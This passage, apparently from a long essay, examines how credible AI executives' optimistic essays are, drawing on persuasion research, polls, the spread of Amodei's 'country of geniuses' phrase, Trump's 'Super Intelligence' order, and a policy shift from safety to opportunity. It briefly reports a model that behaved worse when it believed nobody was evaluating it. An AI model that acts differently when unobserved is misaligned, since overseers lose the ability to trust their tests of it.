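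The discount may be small, though. Wood mentions a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano in which a speaker who said what listeners expected lost a little credibility but persuaded them as well as a speaker they knew nothing about. If that is typical, an executive loses little by praising his own product and gains more by criticising it. Wood adds that researchers have not always found the effects they predicted, perhaps because some participants never expected bias. Some of Altman's readers could also not expect it. *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention OpenAI's funding round, and a reader who hasn't heard of it has one less reason to be suspicious.

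People also seem able to adjust for bias without ignoring what a speaker knows. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked participants to estimate the value of hypothetical used cars from the standard list price, the opinions of people who had examined the car, or both. These people were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral, and they varied in how much they knew about engines. Participants gave more weight to the opinions of sources with more expertise. A sensible buyer who hears a high price from a mechanic who is the seller's friend will take it seriously but lower it somewhat.

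A reader could discount Amodei's forecast the way a car buyer discounts a seller's claims, accepting that he knows a lot about AI but stretching his 5 to 10 years to 15 or 20. But car buyers have some idea of how much sellers exaggerate, because many people have sold cars. Readers have no earlier sales of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to judge by, so they have to guess how much to adjust his forecast.

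### Arguing against your own side

In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published the best-known experiment on speakers who argue against their own interest. Participants read an interview in which either a criminal or a prosecutor argued that the courts and police should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less, but was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* uses the criminal to illustrate its point that people trust a speaker who has nothing to gain.

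Politicians also gain trust by speaking against their own interest. In three later studies, participants saw a candidate either praise an opponent or, more typically, attack the opponent or praise himself. They had more trust in the candidate who praised his opponent, and were more willing to consider voting for him. But a candidate who gains votes this way is no longer acting against his interest, and once voters realise that he knows this, they should trust the praise less. A reputation for caution could help Anthropic in the same way, if nervous companies prefer to buy AI from people who worry about it.

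Speakers can also earn trust by seeming not to be trying to persuade anyone. A textbook chapter published by Macmillan describes a 1962 study by Walster and Festinger, in which participants heard a recording that they believed was two graduate students talking in the next room. Participants moved further towards the students' opinions if they thought the students didn't know anyone was listening. By this logic, Altman's remarks to his staff in October 2026 about ways to develop AI safely might persuade people more than an essay would, since they reached the public through unnamed sources. However, Altman must know that what he tells his staff may leak, because journalists watch his company so closely.

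Some claims may be so extreme that a speaker gains little credibility by arguing against his own interest. Wood designed an experiment in which a student named Jim took either a moderate or an extreme position on restricting pornography at a university, always opposed to the participant's own view. She predicted that people would consider an extreme position biased whatever they knew about Jim. Her prediction follows from social judgment theory, which holds that each person has a range of positions he might accept and that messages far outside it barely persuade him. If that's right, warning against his own product doesn't help Amodei persuade a reader who finds human extinction absurd, and a reputation for caution wouldn't help him persuade one who finds a lifespan of 150 years absurd.

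### What a promise and a warning are worth

A listener can estimate how informative an executive's statement is by comparing how likely the executive would be to make it if it were true with how likely if it were false. The more these probabilities differ, the more she learns from hearing it.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will cure most diseases. She also thinks a chief executive would promise the cures with 90% probability if the claim were true and 80% if it were false, because he wants to raise money in either case. Out of 1,000 claims like this one, he would promise 270 of the 300 true ones and 560 of the 700 false ones. So when she hears a promise, the chance that it's true is 270 out of 830, or about 33%, which is barely higher than her original estimate.

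She also thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular danger from AI is real. She thinks the executive would admit it with probability 0.5 if it were real and 0.1 if it weren't. In 1,000 such cases, the executive would admit 150 real dangers and 70 imaginary ones, so an admission raises her belief from 30% to 150 out of 220, or about 68%.

The table adds three cases that matter for the essays.

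| What the executive does | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Listener's belief, starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises cures | 0.9 | 0.8 | 33% |
| Admits a danger | 0.5 | 0.1 | 68% |
| Writes an essay without mentioning the danger | 0.5 | 0.9 | 19% |
| Admits a danger, and the listener thinks it may be a boast | 0.5 | 0.45 | 32% |
| Admits a danger, and the listener thinks executives hide real dangers and advertise imaginary ones | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% |

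The third row shows that an executive's silence about dangers is also evidence. If a listener expects him to mention real dangers half the time, an essay that leaves them out should make her less worried. That inference would be wrong if he left them out because he was writing about something else. Amodei helps his readers avoid this mistake by telling them he will describe a world where everything goes right. A reader who knows this might think he would stay silent with probability 0.95 if the danger were real and 0.99 if it weren't, and her belief that it is real would fall only to 29%. Altman gives no such notice in *Abundant Intelligence*, where he mentions no danger from AI itself.

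In the fourth row, the listener has decided that a warning makes the product sound powerful, as Bender and Hanna argue. She thinks an executive would be nearly as likely to warn of an imaginary danger as of a real one, so the warning moves her only from 30% to 32%, no more than a promise of cures would. In the last row, she is cynical enough to take the warning as a sign that the danger isn't real. All three listeners heard the same words but interpreted them differently, which could be why some readers thought Amodei was brave when he called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, while others assumed he was promoting Anthropic's share sale.

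An executive can make a warning harder to read as a boast by including details that embarrass his company, as Amodei did when he reported that a model behaved worse when it believed nobody was evaluating it. A determined cynic could still read that report as a boast, because only a capable model can recognise a test.

The six abundance essays should raise the listener's belief by less than six independent promises of cures would. Altman wrote four of them, and all three authors lead companies that need people to believe in AI, so someone who already knows that one of them promises great benefits should hardly be surprised when another does. If the listener treated the essays as independent, each counting as much as the first, her belief would rise from 30% to about 46%.

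People don't do this arithmetic, and few could say what their starting probabilities are. But in the experiments with the lawyer and the criminal, listeners gave more weight to statements they wouldn't have expected from the speaker, as the arithmetic predicts.

### Whether mentioning the other side helps

An executive might also mention the danger to make readers trust him about the cures. Researchers have tested this approach by comparing one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which include an opposing point. They call a two-sided message refutational if it answers that point, and distinguish it from one that only mentions it.

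Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, used 17 messages to check the results of an earlier meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many experiments. Messages that answered the opposing point persuaded people most, one-sided messages came next, and messages that mentioned the opposing point without answering it persuaded people least. Later pooled results show the same pattern for subjects other than advertising, and also show that answering the opposing point makes the speaker more credible. Mentioning it without answering it does not make the speaker more credible, and it makes the message somewhat less persuasive.

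In advertisements, unlike in policy arguments, answering an objection makes no clear difference, though researchers have run few experiments on this. Advertisements that admit a weakness generally seem more credible. Perhaps people expect an advertisement to be all praise, so any admission surprises them, whereas they expect a policy argument to answer objections and notice when it doesn't. How readers respond to an unanswered warning in an abundance essay may therefore depend on whether they read the essay as an argument or an advertisement.

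The essays contain both answered and unanswered points.

| Passage | Point against the author's case | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's opening in *Machines of Loving Grace* | AI has serious risks | None, since he assumes that everything goes right |
| Amodei on medicine | Clinical trials are slow | They go faster for drugs that work very well |
| Amodei on politics | He sees no strong reason for AI to favour democracy | Democracies should gain a lead in powerful AI |
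| Altman on challenges in *The Intelligence Age* | The challenges are extremely high-stakes | None, except that we should work out how to navigate the risks |
| Altman on jobs in the same essay | AI will disrupt the labour market | Most jobs will change slowly, and nobody misses being a lamplighter |
| Altman on alignment in *The Gentle Singularity* | Misaligned AI could do great harm | Solve alignment first, then spread access |
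| Zuckerberg on safety | Superintelligence raises new safety concerns | Meta will be careful about what it releases |

On this evidence, Amodei should gain more from his reply about clinical trials than from his opening remarks on risk. The opening could still help him by addressing a doubt about him as a witness, since he worries about sounding like a propagandist and explains why he usually says so little about the benefits. The experiments on two-sided messages mostly test arguments about the subject rather than the speaker, so they don't show whether this works. It might even backfire, because the Macmillan chapter cites research from 1979 in which people were harder to convince when warned that someone meant to persuade them about an issue they cared about.

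Altman's late paragraph on challenges should help him least. He doesn't say what the danger is, so he can't answer it, and readers have to fill it in for themselves. He offers no reply to readers who already fear extinction and doesn't introduce the concern to those who have never thought about it.

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that a persuader can make, including whether to give one side or two, and found small average differences between the options. For example, a correlation of 0.1 between the kind of message and whether people accept it means that if 45 of every 100 readers accept the weaker version, about 55 will accept the stronger one. The advantage of answering an objection is roughly this size or a little smaller.

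The identity of the speaker may matter more than the wording. According to the meta-analysis *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, differences between speakers accounted on average for 9% of the variation in people's responses, equivalent to a correlation of 0.3, or a change from 35 to 65 readers in 100. But the average covers only studies with statistically significant results. Leaving out experiments in which the speaker made little difference inflates the average, so it doesn't show that the speaker matters three times as much as the wording.

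All of this research also measures how far readers come to agree with the speaker, not how well he has informed them. A writer who gives a neat answer to a real danger may reassure readers who ought to worry. If Altman had added a confident paragraph on why AI will never escape human control, he would probably have persuaded more people, but his essay would have been worse as risk communication.

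### Forgetting who said it

The effect of the source may also fade. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, which argued that shops should be allowed to sell antihistamines without a prescription, was attributed to either a medical journal or a popular magazine. At first, participants discounted the articles from sources they didn't trust. A month later they discounted them less, because they had begun to separate what they remembered from its source.

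Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Later experiments found it mainly under certain conditions, such as when people learn that the source is unreliable only after reading the message. Readers of the essays usually know the author from the start, which makes the effect less likely. People who see only a headline about AI doubling the human lifespan could be more vulnerable, because they may never notice that the forecast came from someone who sells AI, or may later forget it.

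The Macmillan chapter also reports that on questions of fact, people become more confident when someone unlike them agrees, because two similar people may rely on the same mistaken sources. By the same reasoning, Amodei's predictions about biology would be more credible if a sceptical cancer researcher supported them than if another AI executive did. The news reports on his essay included no outside expert of this kind.

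### Recent experiments on messages about AI

Researchers have begun to test how people respond to different descriptions of AI, but none of the three studies below isolated the effect of the speaker or used the abundance essays.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) comes closest in method to what a test of the essays would need. Anthropomorphic language describes a machine in human terms, for example by saying that it thinks or wants. The researchers asked participants for their views on AI before and after reading a randomly assigned packet. Four of the packets described either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy, in human or mechanical terms. A fifth, called "Doomsday", contained articles about severe risks to society. Random assignment let the researchers separate the effect of a packet from the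 effect of answering the same questions twice. They varied the wording and subject but not the speaker, so they couldn't measure the effect of who was speaking.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on AI existential risk, found a much larger change, but its design is weaker. It asked how likely advanced AI was to cause an existential catastrophe if its development continued unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their answers more. Of those who answered afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

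The event included a talk and a two-sided conversation, so the result suggests that people can become more worried even when they hear objections. But everybody attended the same event, so nobody can tell whether the arguments, the speaker or the mood of the room changed their minds. The audience also differed from people who come across an article about Altman in a newspaper, because they had chosen to spend an evening on AI and extinction, and half of them put the risk at 50% or more beforehand.

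*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI experts each read one of four randomly assigned texts. One was by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook. Another, by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, described a vivid scenario of the near future. The third was an older warning by Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that covered neither AGI nor existential risk. The texts differ in argument and style as well as author, so if the experts found Russell more convincing than Aschenbrenner, his reputation and his reasoning would be equally good explanations.

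A direct test would be cheap. Researchers could show participants one passage on curing disease from *Machines of Loving Grace* and attribute it to the head of an AI company, a university biologist or a government official. For each source, some participants could read the passage alone, some with a danger added, and some with the danger and an answer to it, which makes nine versions. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between any two versions equivalent to a correlation of 0.1, the researchers would need about 400 people per version, or 3,600 in all, a third as many as Hoes and Gilardi had.

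The test would still miss the effect of Amodei's own reputation. Participants who know him as a pessimist might trust his hopeful passage more than they would trust the same words from Altman, as the reviewer who called him "not a salesman" did. To find out, researchers would have to use real names and ask each participant what they already thought of Amodei.

### What the public thought of AI companies

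The Pew survey mentioned by *Faster, Please!* shows what many readers already thought about AI when they came to the essays. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, questioned 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts lived in the United States and had written for or presented at AI conferences. Pew asked both groups what effect AI would have over the next 20 years, and combined the answers "very positive" and "somewhat positive". It also asked how confident they were that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

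| Answer | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 44% | 84% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| They have little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

The public was far more hopeful about AI's effect on medicine than about its effect on the country as a whole. Amodei writes in most detail about curing disease, the benefit people find easiest to believe in. Zuckerberg leaves out cures and writes about helping people in their own lives and work, where Pew's respondents were more doubtful.

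The experts were much more optimistic than the public about every benefit in the table but trusted the companies only slightly more, so expertise seems to go with belief in the technology more than in its makers. The experts may know better what AI can do. They may also have been optimistic before they chose a career in AI, or be optimistic because their salaries depend on it. These last two explanations are the suspicions from the river experiment, and they apply to the experts as well as to the executives. AI researchers are also not experts on hospitals, so the 84% who expected better medical care were partly guessing about another field.

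Pew finished surveying the public before Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, so the essays could not have affected these answers. A later poll by Gallup and Bentley University found that 31% of Americans in 2025 trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. Many things besides the essays could explain that rise, including people's ordinary experience with ChatGPT.

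The wording of the Gallup question also limits what it can show. A respondent asked about businesses that use AI may think of her bank or her employer rather than OpenAI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) treats trust in government, in companies and in AI systems separately. Someone can rely on a chatbot for recipes and still doubt that its maker would tell her about a danger.

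*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which American voters thought risks to society as a whole were both more likely and more serious than AI experts did. Both groups favoured regulation. When Altman called the singularity gentle, he was therefore addressing many people who were already worried, and most of the public had little confidence in companies like his. In the worked example, reassurance hardly changes anyone's mind when the speaker would offer it whether or not it was true.

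Polls that ask about "companies" as a group can't show whether Amodei's warnings have led people to trust him more than they trust Altman or Zuckerberg, because a respondent who trusts Anthropic and distrusts Meta has to give one answer for both.

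## Phrases from the essays in policy documents and speeches

AI companies also need to persuade officials, who decide which chips a company may export and how quickly anyone may build a power line. It is hard to tell whether an essay has influenced an official, because a hope such as curing disease could have come from many other sources. An unusual phrase such as "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is easier to trace.

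### A country of geniuses, from workforce to threat

Amodei introduced the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in October 2024 to sum up his six-part definition of powerful AI. He thought of the country as a workforce that could speed up research.

In its February 2025 statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic compared future AI systems to "an entirely new state populated by highly intelligent people appearing on the global stage". It also called them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Anthropic wanted democracies to stay ahead in AI and governments to make AI companies' safety plans transparent. It used the phrase again to describe what could be the largest change to the world's labour market in history.

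A month later, Anthropic (2025) used the phrase in its advice to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for input on a national AI plan. The company called the country of geniuses a "useful conceptual framework" for thinking about powerful AI. It asked for government testing of AI models, tighter controls on chip exports, and 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. It also proposed giving every federal worker an AI assistant, a product Anthropic sells.

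| Date | Speaker and occasion | What the country stands for | Purpose | When it might arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | A scientific workforce | To explain how fast cures could come | As early as 2026, or much later |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, statement on the Paris summit | A new state, then a shock to the job market | To make governments hurry | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
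| March 2025 | Anthropic, submission to the White House | A level of ability, then a force that transforms the economy | To ask for testing, chip controls, energy and data on jobs | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 |
| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | A possible threat to national security | To make readers take five kinds of risk seriously | About 2027 |

Amodei was worried about security long before he thought of the "country of geniuses". He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues had realised AI would probably have serious national security implications when they were measuring much smaller models, before he left OpenAI. His first essay, in 2024, already included a plan for democracies to gain a military lead.

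Dario Amodei can use the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" for both promise and threat without contradicting himself, since a system that could do a century of biology in a decade could also help an army. But a reader who accepts the prediction of such a system in an essay about cures has already accepted the main premise of the argument for chip controls.

Anthropic also changed the definition of powerful AI in its submission to the White House. It listed four properties but left out the millions of copies, their speed and their ability to work together, which make the system a "country" instead of one very capable employee. It left out Amodei's limits on intelligence too, so officials who read only the submission didn't see his reasons why the system might work slowly.

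The date also became firmer. In his essay, Amodei wrote only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. In the submission, Anthropic wrote that it "could emerge" as soon as late 2026 or 2027, but also that it "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. On a web page about the submission, Anthropic cited the essay for the expectation that powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The web page's wording looks more like careless summary than deceit, because the submission is more cautious about the date. An official who read the page would still have thought Amodei was more certain than he was.

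### What changes when software becomes a country

Amodei's 2026 essay compares a building full of processors to a powerful new country and casts the reader as a national security adviser. Gizmodo quoted his remark that the new country has "a time advantage relative to all other countries". Few people know what to do about the processors, but most have some idea of how governments respond to a powerful new state. They spy on it, look for allies and try to keep weapons out of its hands. To a national security adviser, restricting chip sales looks as ordinary as an arms embargo. A reader cast as a safety inspector would first have asked who is building the system and whether they should be allowed to finish.

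Amodei asks what would happen if a country were to "materialize somewhere in the world", by which point a national security adviser could no longer prevent it. The country stands for AI running in a datacenter, but a company decides to build a datacenter, and a government can inspect it, refuse it a permit or cut off its electricity. Picturing a country that nobody built makes it easy to forget the AI companies, although Amodei does list them among those who might misuse AI to seize power.

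The analogy also implies that the geniuses share a purpose. In practice, one copy of a model might be writing software for a customer in Ohio while another drafts a contract for a customer in Lagos. Amodei concedes that the analogy isn't perfect, because the geniuses could be anything from completely obedient to "strange and alien" in their motives. The analogy works best for dangers that resemble war, such as AI turning on people or a state using it for conquest. It works less well for a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot, and it doesn't obviously apply to a false arrest.

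Giving the imagined country a population makes a forecast sound like a count of people who already exist. Amodei wrote "Imagine, say, 50 million people". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported this in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, with a headline that "every AI cluster" will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. The headline presented one imaginary country as a fact about every future cluster. Axios reported that Amodei expected us to face the "stark reality" of the country within a year or two.

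The number is also a poor guide to how much work would get done. Working ten times as fast as people, 50 million geniuses could do the thinking of 500 million people, but they could still all be waiting for the same experiment.

The metaphor conveys to busy officials how large a change Amodei expects, which a list of test scores wouldn't, but it adds no evidence that he is right. If he is, "country" may be the most accurate short description available. If AI instead turns out to be brilliant at programming and unreliable at much else, officials who prepared for a country will have prepared for the wrong thing.

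### The other phrases

Amodei uses "compressed 21st century" to mean a hundred years of medical progress in a few years. The blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quoted the phrase a day after his essay appeared. The blogger hadn't finished reading the essay but wrote that it had already "blown my mind a few times over".

Anthropic did not use the phrase in its Paris statement or its White House submission. Amodei thinks bureaucracy delays clinical trials unnecessarily, which is something governments could address. But in the submission Anthropic asked for faster permits for data centres and power lines, and didn't mention trials. The White House had asked about AI policy, so medicine may have seemed off topic. Even so, the essay told readers mostly about cures, while Anthropic told officials mostly about security, energy and jobs.

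OpenAI's Super Bowl advertisement reused the phrase "Intelligence Age" from Altman's essay. The phrase resembles "Stone Age" and "Bronze Age", names that archaeologists gave to periods long after they had ended, so it makes the arrival of AI seem settled.

Companies borrow phrases from governments too. OpenAI (2025) opened its submission to the White House by quoting one of Trump's executive orders on "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". If those words appeared in a later government document, they might have come from the order rather than from OpenAI.

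It is just as hard to tell who influenced a policy. After the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, but that strict export controls and transparency standards were still needed. In that submission, Anthropic had praised the Trump administration for making energy supply a priority from its first day, so agreement on energy isn't evidence of influence. The evidence would be stronger if the government had adopted something it had previously opposed.

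In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter" was within reach. The phrase comes from Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who told science writers in 1954 that their children would have electricity at home that was "too cheap to meter". He meant that it would cost too little to be worth measuring each household's use. Nuclear power now supplies roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, and household use is still metered. Nuclear fuel is fairly cheap, but the plants are very expensive to build.

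Sam Altman's prediction of intelligence "too cheap to meter" repeats a phrase that Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, used about electricity in 1954. Opponents of nuclear power have quoted Strauss for decades as an example of a broken promise, so the phrase is an odd choice if Altman wants readers to believe him. AI could follow the same pattern as nuclear power, because a single answer costs little while the data centres are very expensive to build. OpenAI already charges software developers for each small piece of text its models read or write. Altman also expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity, so intelligence can be too cheap to meter only if electricity is as well.

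Zuckerberg's phrase "personal superintelligence" describes a product Meta hopes to sell. The word "personal" distinguishes Meta from its competitors, a distinction that isn't useful to a government department.

### How "Super Intelligence" became official

In September 2026 Trump proposed that American government documents call AI "super intelligence". Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) reported that polls on his own social media account supported the proposal. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described it as an attempt to rebrand AI "with an existing term of art". Specialists had long used the term in roughly the same sense as Altman and Zuckerberg.

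On 29 September Trump made the change official with an executive order, which Hindustan Times printed in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, reports and websites, and the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the term "artificial intelligence". Trump argued that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when they first used the old term, and that the new one better captures their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

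Trump's order changed the name but kept its legal meaning. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives the definition in American law: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. A program that filters an agency's junk mail could therefore count as Super Intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) nevertheless announced the order under the words "Ushering in Super Intelligence".

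On the same day, Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on safety controls. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) treated the accord as separate from the order. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* lists Amodei, Zuckerberg and Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, among the signatories. In 2023 Brockman, Altman and Sutskever had used "superintelligence" for future systems that might threaten humanity's existence. Brockman's name is now on documents that use the word in two very different ways, though signing the accord doesn't mean he approved of its title.

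The name spread quickly through the government. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported in early October that the new body would include the vice president and the treasury secretary. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm analysis, noted that the National Institute of Standards and Technology was already updating its communications and that the order imposes no obligations on private companies. On 8 October, Trump posted that the White House considered anyone who still said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*, he later claimed that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory, but did not say for whom.

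Some members of Congress wanted to ban "superintelligence", which they defined differently from the "Super Intelligence" that Trump's order supports. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported their proposal six days before Trump signed the order. Their bills define artificial superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can act to destroy or disempower humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

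Using "superintelligence" as the government's name for chatbots and junk-mail filters makes risk communication harder. When Altman wrote about superintelligence in 2023, readers could tell that he meant something far beyond the chatbot they were using. If people learn the government's meaning, a warning about superintelligence may sound like a warning about products they already use safely. The new name could also frighten people, though Hindustan Times reported that it was meant to improve the technology's image. In a poll the newspaper cited, 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

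The change could eventually affect how the law treats present harms as well. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, and Arnold & Porter warned that a broader or narrower definition could change which products existing laws cover. Only Congress can replace the current definition. If it adopted one limited to the most advanced systems, the kind of facial recognition program that led to Robert Williams's arrest might fall outside laws that now apply to it.

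None of this shows that the essays influenced Trump. The word was well known long before them, partly because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Trump explained the change by telling reporters, "It's not artificial," according to Financial Express' *Trump renames AI to ‘Super Intelligence’*, and Business Today quoted him comparing artificial intelligence to fake news. He said the "biggest, smartest and greatest people" in the world had changed the name. He may have meant the executives, who had certainly helped to make the word familiar, but he didn't mention an essay. Demonstrating influence would require an early draft of the order, a message between its drafters, or an official willing to say where the idea came from.

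Anthropic's submission cites *Machines of Loving Grace* in a footnote, but this shows only that Amodei influenced his own company.

A speech can closely resemble an essay without borrowing from it. At the White House signing, Elon Musk predicted an "age of abundance" in which everyone has better medical care than he does. He added that people used to work as computers, and that he didn't think anyone was pining to go back to doing calculations all day. Altman had made the same argument about lamplighters in *The Intelligence Age*. Musk might have borrowed it, but he is one of Altman's fiercest rivals, and people were defending new machines this way long before either of them had a company.

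## Government policy in 2025, from safety to opportunity

Governments also began to talk more about AI's benefits around the time the essays appeared. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union jointly warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. In February 2025, at a later summit in the same series, the American vice president said he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. Altman and Amodei published three abundance essays between the two summits, so the essays may seem partly responsible for the change.

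### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park and called it the AI Safety Summit. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) starts with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and reaches the risks in its third paragraph. The governments name present harms first, such as bias and threats to privacy, then turn to cyberattacks, biotechnology and AI that people can't control. A short official summary, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023), describes an effort to unlock AI's benefits "by ensuring it remains safe". Even this warning was therefore a two-sided message that presented safety as the way to get the benefits.

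Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. According to the legal database Counsel Stack, Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump's order doesn't contain the word "risk", and it uses "safe" only when it cites the title of Biden's order. It gave officials 180 days to write a plan and told them to look for Biden-era measures that stood in the way of the new policy. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls this a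 "fundamental reorientation" of American policy.

At France's AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said near the start of his speech, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". In *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*, Shivaram (2025) reported that the summit series was becoming less and less about safety.

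The dangers Vance mentioned came mainly from foreign governments that use AI for surveillance, propaganda and war. He was suspicious of American companies that warned about their own products. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. To a cynical listener like him, an executive's warning is hardly evidence of danger.

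Vance refused to sign the summit's final statement, according to Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters. Britain didn't sign either, partly because it wanted more in the text about national security. The Future of Life Institute thought the text was vague and unambitious, so it had urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. A refusal to sign could therefore mean that a government wanted either less attention to risk or more. European leaders were moving towards Vance's position on regulation, though they didn't go as far. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised, "We have to cut red tape and we will", according to Adamson and Madhani's (2025) report, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*.

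### What the new names changed

Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. Fortune (2025) described his message as very similar to Vance's, because he spoke of helping to "unleash AI and grow the economy".

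The British change was smaller than it sounded. Kyle's statement in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) promises prosperity but adds that "None of that is possible unless we can mitigate the risks". He also warned that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* was therefore wrong to report that the institute would drop its focus on the risks of AI. Kyle did exclude bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, expressed concern. Kyle said that other parts of his department dealt with discrimination.

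In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce dropped "safety" from the name of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But the old institute had no power to regulate. It tested models by voluntary agreement, and CAISI would continue to do so.

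MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed this as the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and competition. Most of the tasks on Lutnick's list support MacKenzie's reading, but the instruction that CAISI concentrate on "demonstrable" risks supports Carvao's. Lutnick's examples of such risks were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He did not list loss of human control, and in April Amodei had admitted that nobody had solid evidence of power-seeking by AI in real conditions. If CAISI waits until such a risk is demonstrable, it may start work on it too late.

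In both countries, the change reduced attention to present harms more than to catastrophic risk. The British institute continued to work on weapons risks and the behaviour of the models themselves, but was told not to work on bias. The American government later told its standards agency to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The renamed institutes offered less to people like Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested because of a false facial recognition match, than to people worried about a pandemic.

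### The Action Plan as an abundance text

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered. Its introduction could almost be an abundance essay. It promises new medicines, new materials and the deciphering of ancient scrolls, summed up as "An industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once." It also calls on the country to "Build, Baby, Build!" The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects praise for the plan, including a remark by Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, that it "focuses on the positive benefits of AI".

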